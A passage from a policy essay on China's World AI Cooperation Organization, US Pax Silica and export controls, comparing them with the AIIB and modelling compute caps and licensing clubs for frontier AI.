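| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 code of conduct | Seven rich democracies | Sets voluntary rules for AI developers | A say in the text |
| OECD principles and Global Partnership on AI | Mostly rich democracies, with some developing countries | Sets voluntary principles and supports research | A say in the principles |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including Kenya | Compares ways of testing models | A part in developing the tests |
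| Pax Silica | About two dozen countries | Coordinates supply chains and investment | Shared investments and standing as a US partner |
| US export controls | The United States alone | Restricts chips, chipmaking equipment and, briefly, two models | The technology |

Having no vote on the rules is a different problem from being denied the technology. Analysts interviewed by Reuters, in a report carried by Financial Express, divide power over AI into four layers: access to chips, the ability to train models, access to the latest finished models, and influence over standards. A seat in a standards body helps only with the last, so Zambia, for example, could join every committee that writes AI principles and still lack the chips to run a large model.

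The two groups of insiders also differ. For 18 days in June 2026 the controls applied to foreign nationals generally, so a user in Tokyo or London had no better claim to the two models than one in Lusaka. Japan and Britain help to write the G7's code and belong to the network of safety institutes, but neither guaranteed them access. One government could deny access, and its partners had no vote in its decisions.

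China is outside the G7, the OECD and Pax Silica, and is the main target of American chip controls. But Chinese companies train some of the world's strongest models, so China, unlike most other states in WAICO, can offer other countries access to technology as well as complain about its own lack of access.

### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that October. For about a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*. Then 29 countries signed on the same day, so Chinese diplomats had probably done most of their recruiting in private. China and Zambia also formed a group at the United Nations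 to promote AI training and skills in poorer countries.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, and the signatories became founding members, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi announced the organisation the next day at the opening of the conference.

Eight more countries signed in July, Dominica on the 30th and the other seven on the 31st, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, put the total at 38 on 19 August.

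| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
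| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. SESEC cites a Chinese centre's estimate that these 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate is high for population, since the members have roughly 3.3 billion people, or about 40 percent of the world total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

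No major Western democracy was among the founders, which included both authoritarian governments and countries with competitive elections, such as Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Kenya and Senegal. India, the largest developing country after China, is not a member, and neither are Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have spent heavily on data centres. Apart from China, most members use AI made elsewhere.

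The standing committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the treaty, which makes China's commitment binding, according to a notice in the Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Foreign Ministry, said China was the first country to ratify, according to the business outlet Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Guo described the ratification as a commitment to setting up the organisation, and counted 38 founding members. The ministry had also called the original 29 signatories founding members in July, so the countries that signed two weeks later seem to have the same status.

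### What the members agreed to

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation whose main organs are a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The organisation says any state can apply to join. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and it can admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. Observer status could suit a government that wants to follow the discussions without choosing a side.

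SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build members' ability to use AI through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with suppliers and encourage them to build open-source software together. The third is to help the United Nations carry out its development goals and its Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. The agreement also refers to national sovereignty, safety and ethics.

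The RCC, which brings together communications authorities from former Soviet states, gives a slightly different list of the organisation's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. An organisation that harmonizes standards could gain much more influence over what its members buy than one that only runs courses and introduces buyers to sellers.

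These accounts do not explain how the Council votes, how much members pay, whether they take on binding duties, or how many must ratify before the agreement takes effect. SESEC wrote after the signing that WAICO was still working out its leadership and governance. In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a post on a personal news page, Mchunu (2026) noted that Guo's remarks in November did not provide these details either.

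The same agreement could produce an organisation that China runs or one that it merely hosts, depending on the voting rule. If each of the 38 members has one vote, China needs 19 others for a simple majority. If votes follow contributions and China pays for most of the budget, it could decide everything alone. If the Council works by consensus, any member could block a decision, and common standards might be hard to adopt.

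### What Beijing says it is for

China presents WAICO as a service to poorer countries. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as a response to their call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide". At the launch, Xi promised to help these countries build their skills and avoid a "new historical injustice in AI". He also attacked the use of national security as a reason to restrict technology, plainly a reference to American export controls.

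Some evidence suggests that such an organisation could fill a gap. aicentral cites an academic study from June 2026 that compared WAICO with 15 existing AI governance bodies. Eight were Western or had like-minded members, and none of those eight put development at the centre of its work. A government that mainly wants affordable computing power, or models that work well in its own languages, could reasonably think that those bodies were not addressing its problems.

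Xi's offers were fairly small. China will provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and it plans to bring its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries. Even if only WAICO's 37 other members shared the training places, each would get about 27 a year, and China has offered them to developing countries in general.

China also plans AI cooperation centres with ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. These groups include many countries that have not joined WAICO. India belongs to two of them and is among the countries the centres will serve, according to Financial Express. A government can therefore get much of what China has announced without signing the agreement, so it is unclear what membership adds.

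### Norms, aid or a market for Chinese models

Three experts gave different answers in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments collected by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

Michael Caster, who works on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, thinks WAICO is part of a plan to build institutions under Beijing's leadership and spread its view of how states should govern technology. China's central idea is sovereignty. Stanciuc reports that China said in a paper submitted to the UN in July 2026 that countries have a right "to independently choose their paths" in digital technology. Developing countries may take this as a promise that nobody will lecture them. Caster thinks that in practice the principle means letting governments control information without regard to international human rights law.

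Caster thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing any existing body. If it trains officials, brings ministers together and coordinates research, its members may come to see Chinese practice as normal and then argue for it at the UN or in standards bodies, where it counts for more. This prediction is plausible, and the RCC's mention of technical standards supports it, but Caster calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far.

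Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that norms are the right place to start. She sees WAICO mostly as an "institutionalized container" for things China was already doing with individual countries, such as training and technology projects. Its vague aims remind her of other initiatives China has announced in recent years. She expects it to give China more partners and a regular group of supporters at the UN, and to help Chinese AI enter new markets. Rules might then spread through the systems that countries install, without anyone negotiating a text.

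China's announcements so far best fit Blablová's reading, because the training places and cooperation centres are Chinese programmes that could exist without WAICO. Her reading is also compatible with much of Caster's, since an organisation can begin as a container for aid and later produce standards. The two readings would conflict more sharply if the Council adopted its own technical rules and members started requiring them in government contracts.

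Many Chinese companies release their AI models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up a trained model and run or adapt it. Most of the leading American models are available only through the company that made them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks China wants open models to become the world's default, especially in poorer countries, where price matters more than a small difference in quality. But if everyone can use a model freely, she argues, its maker can't charge much for it, and the companies that are supposed to carry out China's strategy may not earn enough to keep up.

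Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's proposals for governing AI would attract little interest without the country's AI models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model just before the conference. Moonshot said the model was weaker overall than the best American models of the time but beat several slightly older ones.

Countries don't need WAICO to download a Chinese model. Users had already downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models almost a billion times, according to Chatham House, and many of them were presumably in countries that never joined. But countries still need chips to run open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even compressed to four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes more. A ministry in a poor country would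 probably have to rent that capacity. WAICO could be useful if it helped members pool computing power or get it at a discount, but China's announcements at the launch concerned training, centres and weather forecasts.

The supply of Chinese models is not guaranteed either. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights, according to a Financial Times report that Chatham House cites. If downloads were restricted, users could keep running the weights they already had but could not get newer versions, so members that joined to avoid depending on Washington's decisions would depend on Beijing's instead.

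Blablová cites studies that found users could "jailbreak" some leading Chinese models, or get round their safeguards, more easily than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged stricter testing, the benefit would reach well beyond its members, because people everywhere use these models. At the launch, Xi called for monitoring and emergency systems, but it is unclear whether members want WAICO to check the products of its largest member.

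### "You can't have it both ways"

The US State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 partner governments that signed the June statement about joining rival initiatives. Reuters saw the draft, and Outlook Business and Outlook India relay its report. The letter tells the governments to "choose deliberately" and says that taking part in Pax Silica is incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, but a US official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

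The draft letter had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it. The department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. China's embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". On 19 August, Stanciuc still described Washington as drafting the letter.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Washington's Pax Silica on 25 June and Beijing's WAICO on 16 July. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

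Washington has a reasonable argument for making countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. Pax Silica is about trusted supply chains, while WAICO's priorities include technological cooperation and joint research with a group that includes China and Russia. A country that took part fully in both might pass on equipment or knowledge that the United States is trying to keep from China. The US official told Reuters that it was difficult to be a trusted partner in one system while promoting a competing one.

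The argument would be stronger if WAICO required something that Pax Silica forbids. No such duty appears in public accounts of the agreement, so it is hard to say which "expectations" conflict. The United States could protect sensitive technology more precisely by attaching conditions to particular exports, whatever other groups the buyer had joined.

The threat is also awkward to carry out. The United States had welcomed Kazakhstan partly for its large reserves of critical minerals, and expelling it would give up the kind of supplier Pax Silica was meant to secure. Some of the 35 governments had signed only the looser statement, so they could not be expelled from Pax Silica. The warning could matter to them only if they hoped to join later or feared losing other cooperation with Washington.

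It is too early to tell whether the warning works. Stanciuc presents WAICO's growth from 29 to 38 members as happening despite it, but at least eight of the nine new members had signed by 31 July, perhaps before they knew about the letter. In November, Guo still put the total at 38. The letter may have discouraged others from joining, or China may have signed up the willing countries first. A Chinese official told Chatham House's author privately that Beijing planned a vast expansion.

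### Not quite two blocs

Kazakhstan's overlapping memberships are unusual only if the comparison is limited to Pax Silica. Kenya was a founding member of both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. These governments signed in Shanghai without losing any other membership. The American draft letter would change how countries weigh joining WAICO only if they value Pax Silica or hope to join it.

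The UN does not fit into either camp. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference, where he called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. "Every nation needs a seat at the table", he said, according to KBC. His presence gave WAICO some respectability but did not make it a UN body. The General Assembly created the UN's own arrangements in August 2025: a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. A government that wants only to be heard on AI can already speak at the dialogue, but neither arrangement can supply it with chips or models.

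The United States and China have also started to deal with each other directly. After Xi and Donald Trump met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It had produced little by the second week of November. Mchunu reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the technical talks a work in progress and said the two sides should discuss AI safeguards at their next summit.

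If those talks produce rules for the most advanced systems, neither the governments that joined WAICO for a say in AI nor most members of Pax Silica will have helped write them.

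## Which parts of the bank's story carry over to AI?

If the United States and China agreed on rules for the most advanced AI systems, most other governments would have less say than China had at the IMF, where it at least had a seat. The AIIB gives some idea of how they might respond. It is a poorer guide to whether a rival AI institution would end up with rules like those of the bodies it challenged, which matters more for AI than it did for development lending.

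| | The AIIB | AI institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of exclusion | China had a seat but too few votes | Many states have no seat, and some also lack chips or models |
| Cost of a substitute | Cash, which China had | Cash, chips, skilled people and models, which few states have |
| What members gain | Loans, contracts and votes | So far mainly training and contacts |
| What American allies risk | Some mostly symbolic votes against them at the World Bank | Chips, models and a place in Pax Silica |
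| What pushes the rival towards existing rules | Bond investors, co-financing partners, Western shareholders | Mainly foreign markets and developers' own interest in safe products |
| Harm if the rival stays lax | Grows with its lending | For some risks, one developer is enough |

### A seat, a substitute and the price of joining

China's quota at the IMF was about half of what the formula gave it, so when China complained, members could bargain over the difference. Governments that feel left out of AI have no comparable figure to bargain over. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a UN estimate that in 2024 only the G7 countries took part in all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states took part in none.

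Some of these bodies would stay closed to China however strong its AI industry became. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), the study that aicentral cited, classifies fifteen AI instruments and institutions, including WAICO, by whom they admit and what they are for. Several Western-led bodies screen members by shared values such as democracy and human rights, while WAICO's design requires only that a member be a sovereign state. The study classified WAICO from its founders' statements, before anyone had signed the treaty, so its openness was still a promise. China could earn a larger IMF quota by growing richer, but growth wouldn't help it pass a test of political values, so it has a more lasting reason to build its own institution in AI than it had in finance.

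Building a substitute in AI is harder than founding a bank. A bank mainly needs money, and money from one source works as well as money from another. AI also needs advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers, some of which the United States can order not to sell. But a state that only wants to use good models already has a substitute. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong open-weight systems.

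Joining a rival AI body brings smaller rewards than joining the AIIB did. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes three things that leading AI states could share with others: resources, access to AI systems, and profits. China's training places are at most a small gift of resources. China has announced no special access to its models for WAICO members and no profit sharing.

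The risks are larger for an American ally. The earlier model of the allies' rush into the AIIB assumed that American displeasure did 12 units of harm in total, shared among the joiners. That assumption fits diplomatic criticism better than an export ban, because Washington can refuse chips to five countries about as easily as to one. Each joiner might therefore face the full 12 units. If so, Ally A would still join once its gain reached 12, but B, with a gain of 6, would not follow, and the rush would never start.

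The United States would lose sales and goodwill by punishing everyone, so it might not carry out every threat. Its power over supply can also drive countries away. In comments for CEIAS, Veronika Blablová suggests that China might look like the steadier partner because American policy changes so fast.

### What would push an AI rival towards common rules?

The AIIB's safeguards ended up similar to the World Bank's partly because of its drafters' experience, pressure from European members and the convenience of co-financing. Bond investors influenced its caution over Russia more than its safeguards. Some of these forces have equivalents in AI, but most of those equivalents are weaker.

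WAICO doesn't need bond investors because it doesn't lend money. Chinese AI developers do need investors, who expect a return. If Alicia García Herrero is right that open models earn their makers little, those investors may push for cheaper and faster releases as readily as for safer ones.

Chip sellers look more like the AIIB's creditors, since a developer that depends on them has to keep them willing to sell. But creditors reward good conduct with lower interest rates, whereas Washington restricts chips to slow China down and has not offered to lift the controls if Chinese developers adopt stricter safety rules. The controls therefore encourage China to find other suppliers but not to change its safety rules.

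Shared testing is a closer match for co-financing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, explains why governments would need to accept each other's results. A safety institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests, which require access to a model's inner workings, only on models developed in its own country. Before relying on a foreign institute's tests, it would have to check that the methods were sound, much as the AIIB checks that a partner's safeguards are "materially consistent" with its own. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) adds that common methods would spare companies conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

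The international network of safety institutes has already run joint tests, but China does not belong to it. Chinese and foreign experts do work together through less official channels. One researcher in Beijing and another at Cambridge jointly lead the programme that produced the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). A group in China wrote the report, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. It proposes comparable safety tests and a way to verify that developers keep their promises. The people involved could carry methods between countries, as former World Bank staff did for the AIIB, but they cannot commit their governments.

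The same report assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI. Most were better at setting up institutions than at testing models, verifying compliance or holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

The United States and China would also struggle to decide who should run joint tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, and that China has a similar problem.

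A rival also needs established standards to converge on. The AIIB could copy rules that the World Bank had been using for years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety plans of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 54 percent. Much of the shortfall reflects how young the field is, but a Chinese developer could still match a typical competitor's plan and fall far short of the paper's criteria.

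WAICO also has no Western shareholders. China wanted European governments in the AIIB because they brought money and respectability, and they could withhold both during the negotiations. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, and could argue within WAICO for the network's methods, but it has far less leverage than Germany or Britain had in 2015.

Market access is probably the strongest outside force. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bars systems that break its rules from the European market. The Act also treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a possible source of wide-scale harm. A Chinese company that wants European customers has to meet those rules whether or not its government likes them. This pressure is conditional, like a bond investor's, because the company can sell in Europe if it complies.

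One proposal in their review would extend this principle to whole countries. An international body would certify states that enforced common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Most other countries would find it hard to stay out if both the United States and China joined, but if only one did, the plan would mostly divide the market. Trade rules also cover only what a company sells, not a model that a developer trains in secret or uses only at home. And China is courting many customers outside Europe anyway.

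Insurers could demand safety tests before covering an AI developer, as they demand sprinklers before covering a warehouse. But there is little public evidence that insurers have changed how any leading developer trains its models. They are also badly suited to the worst risks, because no insurer could pay for the losses from a global catastrophe.

That leaves the developers' own interests. Seventeen leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five more signed an updated version in July 2025. Thirteen companies have signed commitments on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a government research institute has invited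 companies to register for this year's safety tests. The second version of China's national safety framework also covers catastrophic risks and open models in more depth than the first, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Companies do not always keep such promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them by mid-2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek did not take part in the second Chinese round. It has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but did not publish the results.

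The progress is also uneven. Concordia AI, a safety organisation that tests models independently, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Issue 24 of the newsletter reported that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Chatham House points out that Chinese leaders do say AI must remain under human control, so the think tank's ranking may not be the government's settled view.

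This pattern makes commercial sense. Customers notice when a product leaks their data or helps criminals, and regulators can fine the company that sold it. But few customers would refuse to buy a model because a more advanced one might someday escape control. The pressure to adopt common rules is therefore strongest for ordinary product safety, although a lax developer could do the most damage through other failures, such as losing control of an advanced model.

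### How much one lax developer matters

If the AIIB had scrapped all its safeguards in 2024, about 8 percent of that year's financing from the AIIB, the ADB and the World Bank's two arms that lend to governments would have had no safeguards. That would have been bad for people living near the AIIB's projects, but the projects funded by the other 92 percent would have kept their safeguards and been no less safe.

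Rules for everyday AI products work in roughly the same way. If a tenth of hospitals buy badly tested diagnostic software, patients at the other hospitals are no worse off. Open-weight models are different because once a developer publishes one that is good at helping attackers, other companies' restrictions on similar models lose much of their value, and nobody can recall the copies.

A cap on training is the extreme case. It is meant to ensure that nobody builds a system beyond a certain level until people know how to control it. If one developer builds such a system anyway, everyone faces the danger, and the other developers' restraint has only delayed it.

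Suppose that a treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and that a bloc outside the treaty can manage a training run one-tenth as large. If the bloc's largest run grows 2.5 times a year, it reaches the cap after *t* years, where:

0.1 × 2.5^t = 1

t = ln 10 / ln 2.5 = 2.303 / 0.916 ≈ 2.5 years

The bloc is at 25 percent of the cap after one year, 62.5 percent after two, and 156 percent after three. For most of that time the treaty seems to be working. The growth rate is an assumption, so the table gives the number of years the bloc would take to reach the cap at other rates and from other starting points.

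| Bloc's largest run, as a share of the cap | Grows 1.5 times a year | Grows 2.5 times a year | Grows 4 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| One tenth | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| One hundredth | 11.4 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Export controls on chips move a bloc to the left in this table. If they cut the yearly growth in its computing power from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5, the bloc needs more than twice as long to reach the cap. Better algorithms weaken the cap. If new methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a bloc that starts at a tenth of the cap can match what the cap allows with today's methods in about 1.4 years.

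China would start at more than a tenth. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China's best models are about seven months behind America's. If that lag came entirely from computing power, then at 2.5-fold annual growth China's largest run would be nearly 60 percent of the size of America's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly judge that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years.

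Their proposal sets the limit at 10^24 operations, which some developers have already passed. They estimate that DeepSeek used about four times as much to train R1. An outsider with that much computing power would not need to catch up. They therefore want the treaty to cover every country and to ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

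Finke instead asks how members could protect themselves if an outsider caught up. He recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest builders have finished a leading data centre in about that time. Members could then start building when a rival did, which would preserve their lead, but any member that withdrew would no longer be under the cap.

### A licensing club in three versions

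Suppose a few states with leading AI developers agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence from their joint agency. The other states range from poor countries that could never train such a model to rich ones with energy and plenty of data centres. The club could treat them in three ways.

| | What outsiders receive | What they have reason to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
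| Closed club | Nothing | Build or buy a substitute, and welcome developers who want to avoid the licence |
| Votes without access | Seats on the agency's council | Vote for access or looser rules, and keep building |
| Access in return for inspection | Approved models and computing power, if they accept the limits and admit inspectors | Accept if they trust the supply, and otherwise prepare an alternative |

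The closed club gives outsiders no reason to help it, since they would enjoy some of the safety it provided without joining. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as free-riding, because nobody can limit protection from a global disaster to those who helped provide it. A poor country could free-ride harmlessly, but a rich one might become a haven for unlicensed developers, and one successful haven could defeat the club's purpose.

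Votes alone might not change this. China kept its bank even after the 2010 IMF reform gave it more votes. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing the benefits of AI from sharing power over it, and votes offer only power. They could still help a government defend the rules at home and give it early warning of unfair ones. But a state that has votes and no models has a strong reason to use its votes to get models. The developer states would foresee this and might make their important decisions elsewhere.

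Access is a better reward for membership, because the club can withhold it from those who refuse inspection. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a government, and its own programme would be worth 6 after costs. If losing access would leave the government with nothing, it should accept the offer only if it thinks access is more than 60 percent likely to continue. The suspension of two American models in June 2026 would make a sensible government lower its estimate. The club could raise that estimate by using several suppliers, promising notice before any suspension and letting members appeal.

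Even reliable access may not be enough. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the longer report that Clare and colleagues summarise, lists technological self-determination among the motives for sharing. A government that wants to control its own technology will not be satisfied with access to someone else's. The offer also has to be better than a free Chinese model. If China stayed outside the club, the club's approved models would have to be much better than China's or come with computing power. If China joined, its developers would have to stop publishing models above the limit, which would weaken one of the main attractions of its AI diplomacy.

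Inspection also has a weakness, because it can reveal a violation without stopping it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an agreement based only on verification becomes unstable if members think others could suddenly break out. A club that handed out chips would make a breakout easier unless the chips could block forbidden training. It could instead keep the chips in its own data centres and sell access to them, but its customers would then depend on it more.

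The club would also have to decide how freely members could leave. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries at every stage of development help write the rules, and that a country's compliance be linked to its international reputation to discourage arbitrary withdrawal. Finke also thinks reputation would be the main reason to comply, but argues that states are more likely to sign if they can leave. Both points apply to the access bargain, because an outsider will hesitate to give up its own programme for good, and the club will hesitate to supply a state that could leave at short notice with what it has learned.

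### Four pieces of advice

Prompt approval of the IMF reform would probably not have prevented the AIIB, so the bank is weaker evidence than some people think for the view that established powers should admit rising ones early. The better argument for admitting China to AI bodies is practical. Scholefield and colleagues think a safety treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, and the catch-up arithmetic supports this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) warns that relying heavily on the network of safety institutes could discourage China from taking part, and it suggests a core group that might include China, India and the United Arab Emirates.

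Early admission is risky because a joint test can reveal weaknesses in a model or sensitive methods for finding them, so members would be wise to start with less secret work. Early admission is also hard to arrange. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how bodies such as the OECD began with their existing members and let like-minded outsiders adopt the results. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions usually need a crisis, and recalls that governments at a 2024 UN summit had little appetite or money for anything ambitious on AI. Poorer states are easier to admit because they have few secrets to protect or steal, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from them.

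The Europeans' success at the AIIB suggests a second option, which is to join the rival institution and shape it. But they joined before the bank's treaty was finished, and they brought something China wanted. WAICO's members have already signed their treaty, so new members could influence only what it leaves open, such as working groups and technical standards. A Western government could test its influence with little commitment by becoming an observer and offering help with safety testing. Michael Caster, also writing for CEIAS, sees a danger in lending the organisation respectability, and calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe. That danger is greater at WAICO than it was at the AIIB, because respectability may be most of what a Western member would contribute.

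Washington's draft letter draws a different lesson, that the United States should stay out and deny the rival standing. This failed against the AIIB, partly because the United States offered its allies little in return and could not punish all of them. Chips and models give it more to offer or withhold, so the policy has a better chance of keeping close allies out. But the policy cannot stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model, and most of WAICO's members were never close US allies. Keeping allies out also leaves WAICO without the members most likely to ask for stricter testing.

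The last piece of advice is to accept exclusion because the technology is dangerous. This argument had no real counterpart in 2015, since nobody thought a road loan could kill millions of people. The danger is a good reason to limit who can obtain a model that helps people make weapons, but a much weaker reason to deny other countries a say in those limits. Supporters of exclusion often want other measures too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines controls on the best chips with an international inspection agency. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China the initial seats on their treaty's executive council, but would offer other states security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanction those that still refused to join.

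By this arithmetic, exclusion may gain only months against China and a few years against a weaker bloc. That time could be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control advanced systems, or if governments used it to negotiate inspections. If they did neither, the excluded states would still reach the same dangerous level later, and they would resent their exclusion and have no inspectors monitoring them.

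### Rivals that went another way

The AIIB is only one case, and it is unusually tempting to learn from because it survived and behaved well. The Soviet Union and its allies founded Comecon, an organisation for trade and economic planning, in 1949, partly in response to American aid to western Europe. It never adopted Western trade rules, and its members dissolved it in 1991. Seven South American governments agreed to set up the Bank of the South in 2009, but it never became a working lender.

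Comecon kept different rules for more than forty years, largely because its strongest member wanted them and the others had little freedom to leave. WAICO's members are much freer. Many buy American technology and belong to other AI bodies, so they could ignore rules that hurt them. But WAICO resembles Comecon more than the AIIB in that it does not have to satisfy Western creditors or shareholders to operate.

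The AIIB's story also depended on accidents that would be hard to repeat. The World Bank was revising its safeguards just as the new bank needed some, experienced drafters were available, and Britain went against American wishes by applying to join three weeks before the deadline for founding members. We can't tell from a single case which of these mattered most. The AIIB is stronger evidence that a Chinese-led institution can adopt other people's rules than that WAICO will do so.
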